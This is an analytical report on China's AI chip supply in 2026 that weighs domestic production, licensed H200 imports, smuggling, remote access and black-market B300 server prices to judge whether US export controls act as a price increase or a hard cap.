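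SMIC's factories have almost no spare capacity either. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who puts SMIC's utilisation at 98%. SMIC itself reported 97.3% for the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Both figures cover the whole company, which mostly makes chips for consumer electronics, cars, phones and computers. They don't show that processors have replaced memory as the main shortage.

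SMIC's results show how a chipmaker responds to higher prices in the short run. Its total capacity grew by 1.8% in the quarter, to 1.12 million wafers a month (counted as 8-inch wafers). Average revenue per wafer was about 11% higher than a year earlier, partly because SMIC sold more expensive products. 付 and 王 (2026), in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, report that demand for the power-management and memory chips used in AI servers was outgrowing capacity, so SMIC shifted production from phone chips to these chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates in China*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the company shifted capacity towards Chinese customers. So SMIC can move wafers from one product to another within months, but its total output grows slowly.

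As a result, buyers have to queue for chips. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists* that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August. Kok and colleagues report that by November, buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Paying more can move a developer up the queue but doesn't shorten it. The same is true of HBM, because Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers compete with Huawei for CXMT's output.

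### Legal imports and Beijing's limit

China's legal imports up to 2025 were mainly Nvidia's weakened chips. In ChinaTalk's count, about 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of the total of 460,000 H100-equivalents. Measuring H20s in H100-equivalents understates their value for running models, which depends heavily on memory.

By May 2026 the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But the Chinese government then held the chips back. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If all ten approved buyers got that many, the total would be 100,000. An earlier press report suggested that the Chinese government might eventually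 approve up to 200,000, for training only, because it wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, which would be 80,000 chips at an illustrative $30,000 each. At that price, the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong would have cost about $18 billion. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high, unless Nvidia sold many more chips in earlier quarters or the chips reached Hong Kong by other routes.

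If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal a third of all the AI computing power inside China in early 2026. Beijing could release them within weeks, but until it does, Chinese companies can't bring them in at any price, apart from the small quantities that intermediaries have moved by indirect routes. Of the four sources, licensed H200s are therefore the clearest case of a quantity ceiling. But the ceiling is enforced by the Chinese government, which wants to reduce dependence on American technology.

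Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that need no American licence. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card had a quarter of an H100's speed, the order would equal 750,000 H100s, nearly as much as Huawei's output for the year. These are orders, not deliveries, and either government could still block them. Even so, they show that companies with enough money can legally buy a lot of computing power if they accept cards that are less suited to training.

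### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. It allows for false allegations and assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80% of all smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

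On these estimates, smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two thirds, and the rest of the increase came from faster chips. Smugglers can therefore supply more computing power without moving more chips.

Some of the growth came after the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. The *Financial Times* found that dealers sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in China in about the next three months. This is the best evidence that smugglers respond quickly when buyers can't get chips elsewhere, but it doesn't measure the response precisely. New chip models became available at the same time, and Epoch AI's simulation already assumes that the largest dealers handled more during those months.

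Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of documented smuggling. If undetected smuggling is similarly concentrated, supply depends on a few large operations, and one successful investigation could remove more chips than higher prices would bring in for some time. World supply does not limit smuggling, since the amount smuggled in 2025 equals only about 2% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

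The research company SemiAnalysis thinks the total is higher. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) report that it has traced more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to China, excluding chips designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of Jensen Huang's departure* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. Including the rest of the server, an H100 draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would mean 1.2 million chips if all were H100s, or 840,000 if all were B200s, and that many B200s would be worth 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

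SemiAnalysis published part of its evidence three weeks later in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which finds that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. This is because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia appear only in China's figures. The statistics also cover ordinary servers, which are legal, but the servers arriving by these routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive.

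Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is about 27,500 servers, which would draw nearly 0.4 gigawatts if they held B200s. The public statistics therefore support about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on private data, including data on re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. The total is still plausible, because if smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as in 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate would rise to 1.14 million H100-equivalents, close to the lower conversion.

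### Remote access

Unlike smuggling, remote access was mostly legal until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes more than $21 billion of investment in AI data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60%.

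Estimates of how much AI computing power Chinese companies get from overseas data centres and smuggled chips agree fairly well. Kok and colleagues cite Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, who thinks overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. They also cite the Institute for Progress, which projected that this overseas supply would be about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Those two figures imply a Chinese total of about 3.3 million. Grunewald (2026) finds in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, while ChinaTalk's figures put the share at slightly more than half.

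ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. A reader's objection to this seems right, because the chips in a data centre exchange data mainly with each other, and the developer only has to send instructions and training data and collect the finished model. Chinese rules against sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

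Before the American rule in November, the Institute for Progress expected remote capacity to grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. One year's growth would have exceeded Huawei's entire 2026 output. Growth was limited mainly by building time, electricity and Nvidia's production, and a Chinese tenant could partly get around these limits by outbidding other customers for existing space. Under the new rule, offering a higher rent doesn't help if the supplier can't get an American licence.

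Suppliers reacted within days. Kok and colleagues report that banks paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, and that at least two server makers suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. Nanos and colleagues add that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The halt probably also reduces smuggling, since smuggled servers pass through the same countries.

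### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

In early 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast on The Substrate how many AI chips China would acquire that year, excluding remote access. He used a simulation like ChinaTalk's, with a range for each source. The median was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a later version of the B200, and 320,000 of them have about as much 8-bit computing power as 730,000 H100s. Grunewald estimated this would be enough to train about six models the size of xAI's Grok 4 at once.

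Legal imports of H200s were forecast to supply about 60% of the total, or roughly 440,000 chips. Reports from Hong Kong suggest that Nvidia sent at least that many towards China, but only a fraction got in. If 100,000 H200s got in and everything else matched the forecast, China would have acquired about 170,000 B300-equivalents, near the bottom of the range.

The forecast gave Huawei about 25%, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald argued that China could make plenty of processors but had too little HBM to turn them into finished chips. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei is almost five times as high, yet it supports Grunewald's argument. Only about 160,000 of the estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents use HBM that China made or smuggled in during the year. The rest use slower memory or older supplies of HBM, which can keep output high for a while even when HBM is scarce.

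In the forecast, smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through front companies supplied the remaining 15%, or about 110,000 H100-equivalents. That now looks too low, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone was more than four times as high. Grunewald expected smugglers to supply more chips when prices rose. If they do, Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s gave them more customers than the forecast allowed for, and the expensive servers in the 2026 trade statistics are consistent with that.

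### How fast Chinese production can grow

Huawei's output may not grow in 2027. Epoch AI expects CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, up from about 120,000 in 2026. Growth at a constant rate between those years would put the 2027 figure at about 350,000. If Huawei also makes as many 950PRs as in 2026, its 2027 total would be 730,000, down from 880,000 in 2026, because the foreign stockpile will have run out.

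More smuggled memory could fill the gap. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible and notes that Huawei's output would still be 11% of Nvidia's. But that output would be nearly four times the computing power that all Chinese companies had in early 2026, and even a tenth as much smuggled HBM would roughly double Huawei's output.

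By 2028, the weakness of each Chinese chip will matter more. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11. But Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. This widening gap is largely due to controls on lithography machines, which print the circuits on a wafer. The controls keep SMIC on processes that fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's. Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030.

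A chip designer can compensate with larger processors, but more of them will be defective. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working processors falls exponentially with their area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre processors would work. By the same formula, the yield would be 18% at 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of the processors in the 910C, and 35% at 400, roughly the size of those in the 950. The smaller design would therefore produce about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

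Production could grow much faster towards 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That estimate is very rough, because it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. It still suggests that the supply of Chinese chips could be close to fixed in 2027 but far more flexible by the end of the decade.

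### Does scarcity pay for its own remedy?

Critics argue that the controls cause some of this growth. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) says that a chip shortage caused by US controls gives Huawei a larger market and so a reason to invest more. It recommends selling China good chips, but not the best ones, to weaken that incentive.

SMIC's operating profit doubled in a year and its revenue rose by a third, which fits the first half of the argument. Higher profits make expansion easier to finance, and memory makers have a similar reason to use more of their wafers for HBM.

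Events in 2026 counted against the second half of this argument. Washington allowed sales of the H200, as Brookings recommended, but Beijing kept most of the chips out and so preserved the market for Chinese products itself. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes an aggressive Chinese push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The observers Ma quotes say that the move to domestic chips will continue whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. If so, American sales would add to China's computing power without doing much to slow its chip industry. One year is not a conclusive test, though, because Chinese officials might have been less strict if they had trusted the offer to last.

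Defenders of the controls reply that money can't buy the machines and memory that Huawei lacks. CFR, the American foreign policy think tank, writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, that is roughly true of the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, which come to about a 200th of Nvidia's output in 2026. It is far from true of Huawei's total output of 880,000, which multiplied by a hundred would be 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will make in 2026. CFR makes a more useful comparison when it estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029.

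The equipment controls also have gaps. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits from 2030, which would partly make up for its lack of advanced lithography. Epoch AI finds that the controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding these layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Some machines for making the vertical connections do need a licence, and these machines matter most for stacks of three or more layers. Scarcity therefore does lead to investment in replacements, but the controls delay the results by several years and steer the money towards methods they don't cover.

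### From the most fixed source to the least

The table ranks the sources by how nearly fixed the supply from each was at the end of 2026. It divides Chinese chips by memory type because the two kinds respond differently to price. The last two columns are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Source | Latest quantity | Main limit | Effect of a higher price within a year | Effect over several years |
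|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | Up to about 100,000 admitted, 600,000 in Hong Kong | Approval in Beijing, then American licences | Almost none | Depends on both governments |
| Chinese chips with HBM | About 490,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | Supply of HBM | Very small | Large, mostly after 2028 |
| Remote access | About 1 million H100-equivalents in use | American licences since November 2026 | Small, but large before November | Depends on licences and enforcement |
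| Chinese chips with slower memory | About 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | SMIC's capacity and the chips' limited uses | Moderate | Large |
| Smuggling | About 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | Enforcement and a few large routes | Moderate to large | Uncertain |

The third and last places in the ranking are the least certain. Remote access could again become the most responsive source if American officials grant licences for it freely or data centres find ways to hide their customers. Smuggling could become much closer to a fixed quantity if server makers keep refusing to ship to South-east Asia.

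How much total supply responds to price depends mainly on smuggling. Suppose buyers in mainland China get 880,000 H100-equivalents a year from Huawei, 100,000 as H200s and 480,000 from smugglers, and only smuggling responds to price. If doubling the price raises smuggling by half, total supply grows by 16%, an elasticity of about 0.2. At that elasticity, buyers would have to spend about 47 times as much to double total supply. If doubling the price triples smuggling instead, total supply grows by two thirds, the elasticity is about 0.7, and buyers would have to spend about five times as much.

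## What do chip prices inside and outside China show?

Smugglers' asking prices are easier to find than their sales figures. In late November 2026, dealers in Shenzhen were asking around $3 million for an Nvidia server that costs about $550,000 in the United States. This gap is strong evidence that the controls keep many of these servers out of China, but it doesn't show how many more would arrive if buyers offered $4 million.

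### Asking prices for a B300 server

The best-documented product is a server with eight B300 chips, which Nvidia began shipping in September 2025. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, a Reuters report (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), puts its price in China at about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) reports a price of over 8 million for June. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, gives 5.5 to 7 million for April, over 15 million for September and over 17 million for October 10.

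The latest quotes are in dollars. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives $2.8 million on November 9. The price had reached as much as $3.4 million by November 26, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported $3 million.

The table converts yuan to dollars at the April 30 rate of 6.83 for prices up to June, and at 6.7, the rate 财经杂志 used, for prices from September. It uses a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 from April.

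| Date | Asking price in China | In dollars | Ratio to US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $590,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan | $810,000 to $1.02 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| June | over 8 million yuan | $1.17 million | 2.1 |
| September | over 15 million yuan | $2.24 million | 4.1 |
| October 10 | over 17 million yuan | $2.54 million | 4.6 |
| November 9 | about 19 million yuan | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
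| November 26 | up to 23 million yuan | up to $3.4 million | up to 6.2 |
| December 3 | about 20 million yuan | $3 million | 5.5 |

The US price is uncertain. If it were $600,000, the last ratio would be 5.0. Thubron puts it at about $400,000, which would raise the June ratio to 2.9.

The Chinese price rose about fivefold in a year and the US price by about a tenth. American rules barred sales of the B300 to China throughout, so a new ban on the chip can't explain the rise. Pan and colleagues' sources attribute it to growing demand and a crackdown on smuggling, including the prosecution in March of a co-founder of Supermicro. Three Chinese model developers reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level. The price alone can't show how much of the rise came from reduced supply and how much from higher demand.

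Earlier markups were much smaller. In 2024, even though the A100 was already under export controls, a server with eight of them rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported a markup of about 50% on servers with eight B200s.

James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that A100 servers had tripled in price by June 2026, from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. Buyers who couldn't get or afford a B300 were bidding for older chips instead. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in about six months.

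Older Huawei chips stayed cheap to rent. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026), a note from a Chinese price-reporting agency, found servers with eight Ascend 910Bs renting for 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month in July. A month later, SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) put the rent for H200s at six to ten times as much. If a 910B has about a third of an H200's speed, each unit of computing power cost at most half as much on the 910B. The shortage was therefore mainly of strong chips that run Nvidia's software. Huawei's newer chips had long waiting lists, but developers who could adapt their work to older Ascends could still rent computing power cheaply.

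### Why rents and server prices moved apart

In April the highest rent for a B300 server in China was 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.76 per chip per hour. Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing capacity, has an index of rents outside China. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that this index rose steadily from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. Renters in China were therefore probably paying no more in April than renters elsewhere, even though a server cost 1.5 to 1.9 times as much in China as in the United States.

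Remote access is a plausible explanation. A Chinese developer that could rent B300s in Malaysia had little reason to pay much more for the same chips in Shanghai, so foreign rents held down Chinese ones. Foreign server prices didn't hold down Chinese ones in the same way, because nobody could legally move the servers into China. The comparison is rough, though, because the Chinese rent is for a one-year contract and the index may reflect shorter ones, which usually cost more.

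The low rents also cast some doubt on the server quotes. An owner who paid 7 million yuan and charged 190,000 yuan a month would need 37 months to recover the price, not counting electricity. An American owner who paid $550,000 would need 21 months at the November 2025 rent and about a year at the October 2026 rent. To recover 20 million yuan in 37 months, a Chinese owner would have to charge about $14 per chip per hour, nearly twice the rent outside China.

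Buyers may have expected rents to rise or hoped to resell the servers at a profit, or few of them may have paid what dealers were asking. H200 rents rose from 120,000–135,000 yuan a month to 140,000 by early August, a modest increase compared with the near doubling of B300 server quotes between June and September.

### The market after the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its remote access rule on November 16, and the rule took effect three days later. This created something close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions in one market and a similar market serves as a comparison.

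Outside China, the B300 index fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. Inside China, 方 reports, B300 rents rose by almost 10% from mid-November. If both figures are right, Chinese rents rose by about 18% relative to foreign ones. The reports don't give the level of Chinese rents, so they don't show how large the gap had become.

A binding restriction should lower chip rents outside China and raise them inside. Chinese tenants who lose access to data centres abroad leave empty capacity there, and its owners cut their prices to find new customers. Those tenants then look for chips at home and bid up rents. Global events, such as a popular new model or a shortage of memory, would normally push both rents the same way. If the rule had made no difference to anyone, the gap between the two rents would not have changed.

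Other evidence fits this account. Stan cites Liquid Compute's chief executive, who said that Asian data centres with Chinese customers were trying to sell spare capacity in the United States and western Europe. Stan's *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) adds that sellers were offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving China.

The timing is less clear, because the index fell over more than three weeks, two of them before the announcement. Nvidia had also begun to restrict Chinese rentals itself. A week before the rule, Downing reported that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. Some of the adjustment may therefore have happened before mid-November, and a comparison that starts then would miss it. There was also no clear glut outside China, since new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

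### Why the divergence can't show how supply responds

A tax could also have made chip rents inside and outside China diverge. If the United States had charged Chinese customers $2 per hour for each chip they rented abroad, instead of requiring licences, some would have switched to renting in China, and rents would have moved apart until the gap reached about $2. The opposite movements in rents are evidence that the restriction mattered, but they don't show whether it acted as a price increase or a hard cap.

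The size of the rise in China doesn't settle the matter either. For small changes, the rise in price is roughly

price rise = *s*/(ε + η),

where *s* is the percentage by which demand grows at the old price, ε is the elasticity of supply, and η is the elasticity of demand. Suppose η is 1. A 10% rise in rents then fits a completely fixed supply if returning tenants added 10% to demand. It fits an elasticity of 2, a very responsive supply, if they added 30%. Nobody has reported how many tenants returned.

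The experiment was also too short to distinguish a steep supply curve from a vertical one, because hardly any new servers can arrive in the first few weeks in either case. In the forward contracts that 财经杂志 describes, buyers agreed on a price up front and sellers promised delivery in four to twelve weeks. Servers that smugglers ordered in response to the November prices would mostly reach China between mid-December and February.

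A smuggler who could buy a server for $550,000 and sell it in Shenzhen for $3 million would have $2.45 million left for costs and profit. Very little of that goes to transport or brokerage. One broker in the magazine's investigation would have accepted $5,000 for arranging a sale. Another moved two B300s from Japan in the spring without knowing what they were worth, and had thought 10,000 yuan was a fair reward. The large profits went to companies outside China that could get servers from Nvidia's suppliers.

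Getting the servers is the hard part. A buyer needs Nvidia's approval and must state how it will use them, and the manufacturer inspects the site for orders of eight or more. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, alleging that managers at the local branches of Nvidia and Supermicro helped a company pose as the real user. If higher prices attract more such insiders, the markup pays for a larger supply. If the few people in a position to help are already doing so, the markup is mostly quota rent, and a higher one would increase their profits without increasing supply.

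### Problems with the price data

The table has eight rows but fewer independent observations. The June reports by Thubron, James and Il Sole 24 Ore all repeat one *Financial Times* article, and the late-2025 figure of 4 million yuan comes from the same anonymous sources as Reuters' April figure.

Most quotes are offers rather than completed sales, and many offers in Shenzhen never result in a sale. One trader in the magazine's investigation flew there in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. Outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, the trader found 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen. A seller who did seem to have one server would sell it only if the buyer also ordered about eight for later delivery. After two months the trader had not completed a sale. When dozens of brokers advertise the same server, the market looks much bigger than it is.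 A broker who has no server also loses nothing by quoting a high price.

Some offers are scams. One group of buyers paid more than 8 million yuan for memory chips through an intermediary who emptied the account and left the country. Buyers also send brokers forged bank records. Honest deals fail too, over tax disputes or because a bank won't transfer the money.

On September 8 a dealer offered a B300 server on a forward contract for 10.3 million yuan, with delivery in four to eight weeks, when servers for immediate sale cost more than 15 million. The seller would owe a 30% penalty, about 3.1 million yuan, for reselling the server to somebody else. A seller with a server in hand could therefore break the contract, pay the penalty and still make at least 1.6 million yuan more than by honoring it. Sellers often did this, according to the trader, and many servers on the spot market came from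 broken contracts. The low forward price probably reflects this risk and the risk that officials seize the server on the way. In September, the forward price was 2.8 times the US price, and the spot price was 4.1 times the US price.

Tax also accounts for part of the markup. China charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports, and the September contract included it. If the late-2025 price of 4 million yuan also included it, the price without tax was about $518,000, 4% above the US price. Removing the tax from a price of 20 million yuan lowers the ratio from about 5.5 to 4.8.

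Waiting time also inflates the ratio. The Shenzhen quotes are mostly for servers that are supposedly available immediately, while the US price is for an order that takes 26 to 40 weeks. At $7.19 per chip per hour, eight chips earn $250,000 to $390,000 in that time, before running costs. An American buyer might therefore pay $800,000 to $940,000 to have a server immediately. $3 million is three to four times that amount, which is still a very large markup but well below five or six times.

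A B300 server holds 2.3 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory as well as ordinary memory, so when memory gets more expensive, the server's price rises both inside and outside China. Comparing a current Chinese price with an out-of-date US one therefore makes the Chinese markup look too big. Servers with the same chips can also hold different amounts of ordinary memory, and few of the quotes list the amount, which makes prices harder to compare.

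Chip rents were rising worldwide before November. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May, while rents on two-year contracts had risen by 14%. So a rise in Chinese rents over several months is weak evidence about export controls unless it exceeds the rise elsewhere.

Some errors make the shortage look smaller than it is. Many large Chinese technology companies avoid owning restricted Nvidia hardware because they fear American sanctions, so the black-market price leaves out much of what they would pay for a legal server. The price of a single server may also be a poor guide to the price of a large cluster. In the same fortnight, 方 reported that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300s and were steering buyers to older chips, and Ferreira reported that B300s were openly on sale. Both reports can be true if dealers have a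 few servers but far too few for a developer that needs a thousand.

### The volume data that would settle it

A researcher needs to know how many servers arrived at each price to tell a steep supply curve from a vertical one. The price of a B300 server in China rose from 7 million yuan in April to 15 million in September. If 1,000 servers a month reached China at the April price, 1,000 a month would still arrive at the September price with a vertical supply curve. About 1,170 would arrive with an elasticity of 0.2, and about 1,560 if every doubling of the price raised deliveries by half.

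Telling 1,000 from 1,170 would require a count accurate to within a few percent. The available estimates are far less precise. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is more than five times the lower end.

The reason for the price rise matters too. When a prosecution closes a smuggling route, the price rises and deliveries fall, which shows how buyers react to a higher price. A price rise shows how smugglers react only if demand changes while the difficulty of smuggling stays the same. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s was a better test of smugglers' reactions, because it left Chinese companies short of chips without directly affecting the routes for B300s. The November rule was a worse test because, although it sent customers back to the Chinese market, Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries at about the same time,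 which would make smuggling harder.

The most useful record would list completed deliveries by month, chip and order size, with the price on the day the buyer ordered. It would have to cover several chips, because smugglers might bring in more H200s while deliveries of B300s stayed level. Customs statistics could supply some of this, though they often don't identify the chips inside a server. Rental prices would be easier to track. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rental index based on surveys of many cloud companies and their customers, with separate prices for each chip and contract length. A similar survey inside China could also record how many chips each company had available to rent out.

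The B300s that went on sale across Asia in November provide a simpler test. If they stay outside China for months while buyers in Shenzhen actually pay $3 million for a server, China's supply is close to a hard cap. If thousands of them reach Chinese data centres and the price falls, buyers in China can still get more chips by paying smugglers.

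## Has the shortage limited what Chinese developers build?

By mid-2026, chip shortages had forced some Chinese developers to turn customers away, but the best Chinese models had not clearly fallen further behind American ones. In November 2026, several large developers expected their next models to take longer. Companies' decisions about spending, customers and release dates are a second test, besides prices, of whether the controls act as a price increase or a hard cap.

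If export controls act as a price increase, a developer spends more on chips and earns less profit, but it can still release models on schedule and serve every customer who covers the higher cost. If they act as a hard cap, the developer leaves part of its budget unspent, rations customers, and releases new models late. But if the cap applies to the whole country and sellers let prices rise, rich companies bid against each other and may still spend their whole budgets, as they would under a price increase. Money goes unspent mainly when sellers make buyers queue at a fixed price, or when companies refuse to buy smuggled chips.

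### Spending and profits

In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This is what a developer would say if the controls were a hard cap rather than a price increase. But in the same year, servers with older A100 chips rented for less in China than in the United States, so Liang was probably short of newer chips in the large numbers that training requires.

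Tencent is the clearest case of a company with money left over. In November 2025 it said that its capital spending for the year would fall short of its forecast, and its managers blamed the supply of AI chips. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier. The company had found something to spend the money on within a year, which fits a price increase better than a hard cap.

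Tencent's equipment purchases grew less than its spending. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027. If the average price had doubled, six times the money would have bought about three times the equipment. Tencent had also made unusually large advance payments.

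Tencent's operating profit fell by 6%, but 郑 (2026) reports in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* that it would have risen by 8% without AI products. That also fits the view that export controls act as a price increase, although a company that gives away a new AI service loses money on it whatever chips cost.

Alibaba's accounts are harder to interpret. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, partly because chip components cost more. The division that develops its Qwen models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, three times as much as a year earlier. The profit margin of its cloud business, which rents out computing power, rose from 11.6% to 14.5% in one quarter. A chip shortage could explain both the loss and the higher margin, since it hurts companies that need chips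 and helps those that already own them, and Alibaba is in both groups. Growth alone could also have raised the cloud margin.

Alibaba's capital spending fell by a quarter from the previous three months. 凤凰网 suggests that this reflects the timing of chip deliveries and warns against reading much into one quarter's figures. The company's plans are better evidence of a hard cap. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower both its total investment and its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. He also cut the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%.

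Higher chip prices can also reduce investment, because they make some data centres unprofitable. But Wu blamed export rules and uncertain supply, and expected growth to exceed 50% again in the second half of 2028, once Alibaba's own chip unit, T-Head, produces more. A company would plan this way if it thought it could not buy enough chips at any price for about two years, but could after that. Even the lower forecast implies substantial growth, so if there is a ceiling, it rises every year.

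### Customers turned away

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025. An Asia Society article reports that demand overwhelmed Zhipu's servers, and the company limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number. The same article describes frequent slowdowns and faults in DeepSeek's service.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, had the same problem with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released on July 16, 2026. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because two days of heavy demand had nearly exhausted its capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the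 best American models.

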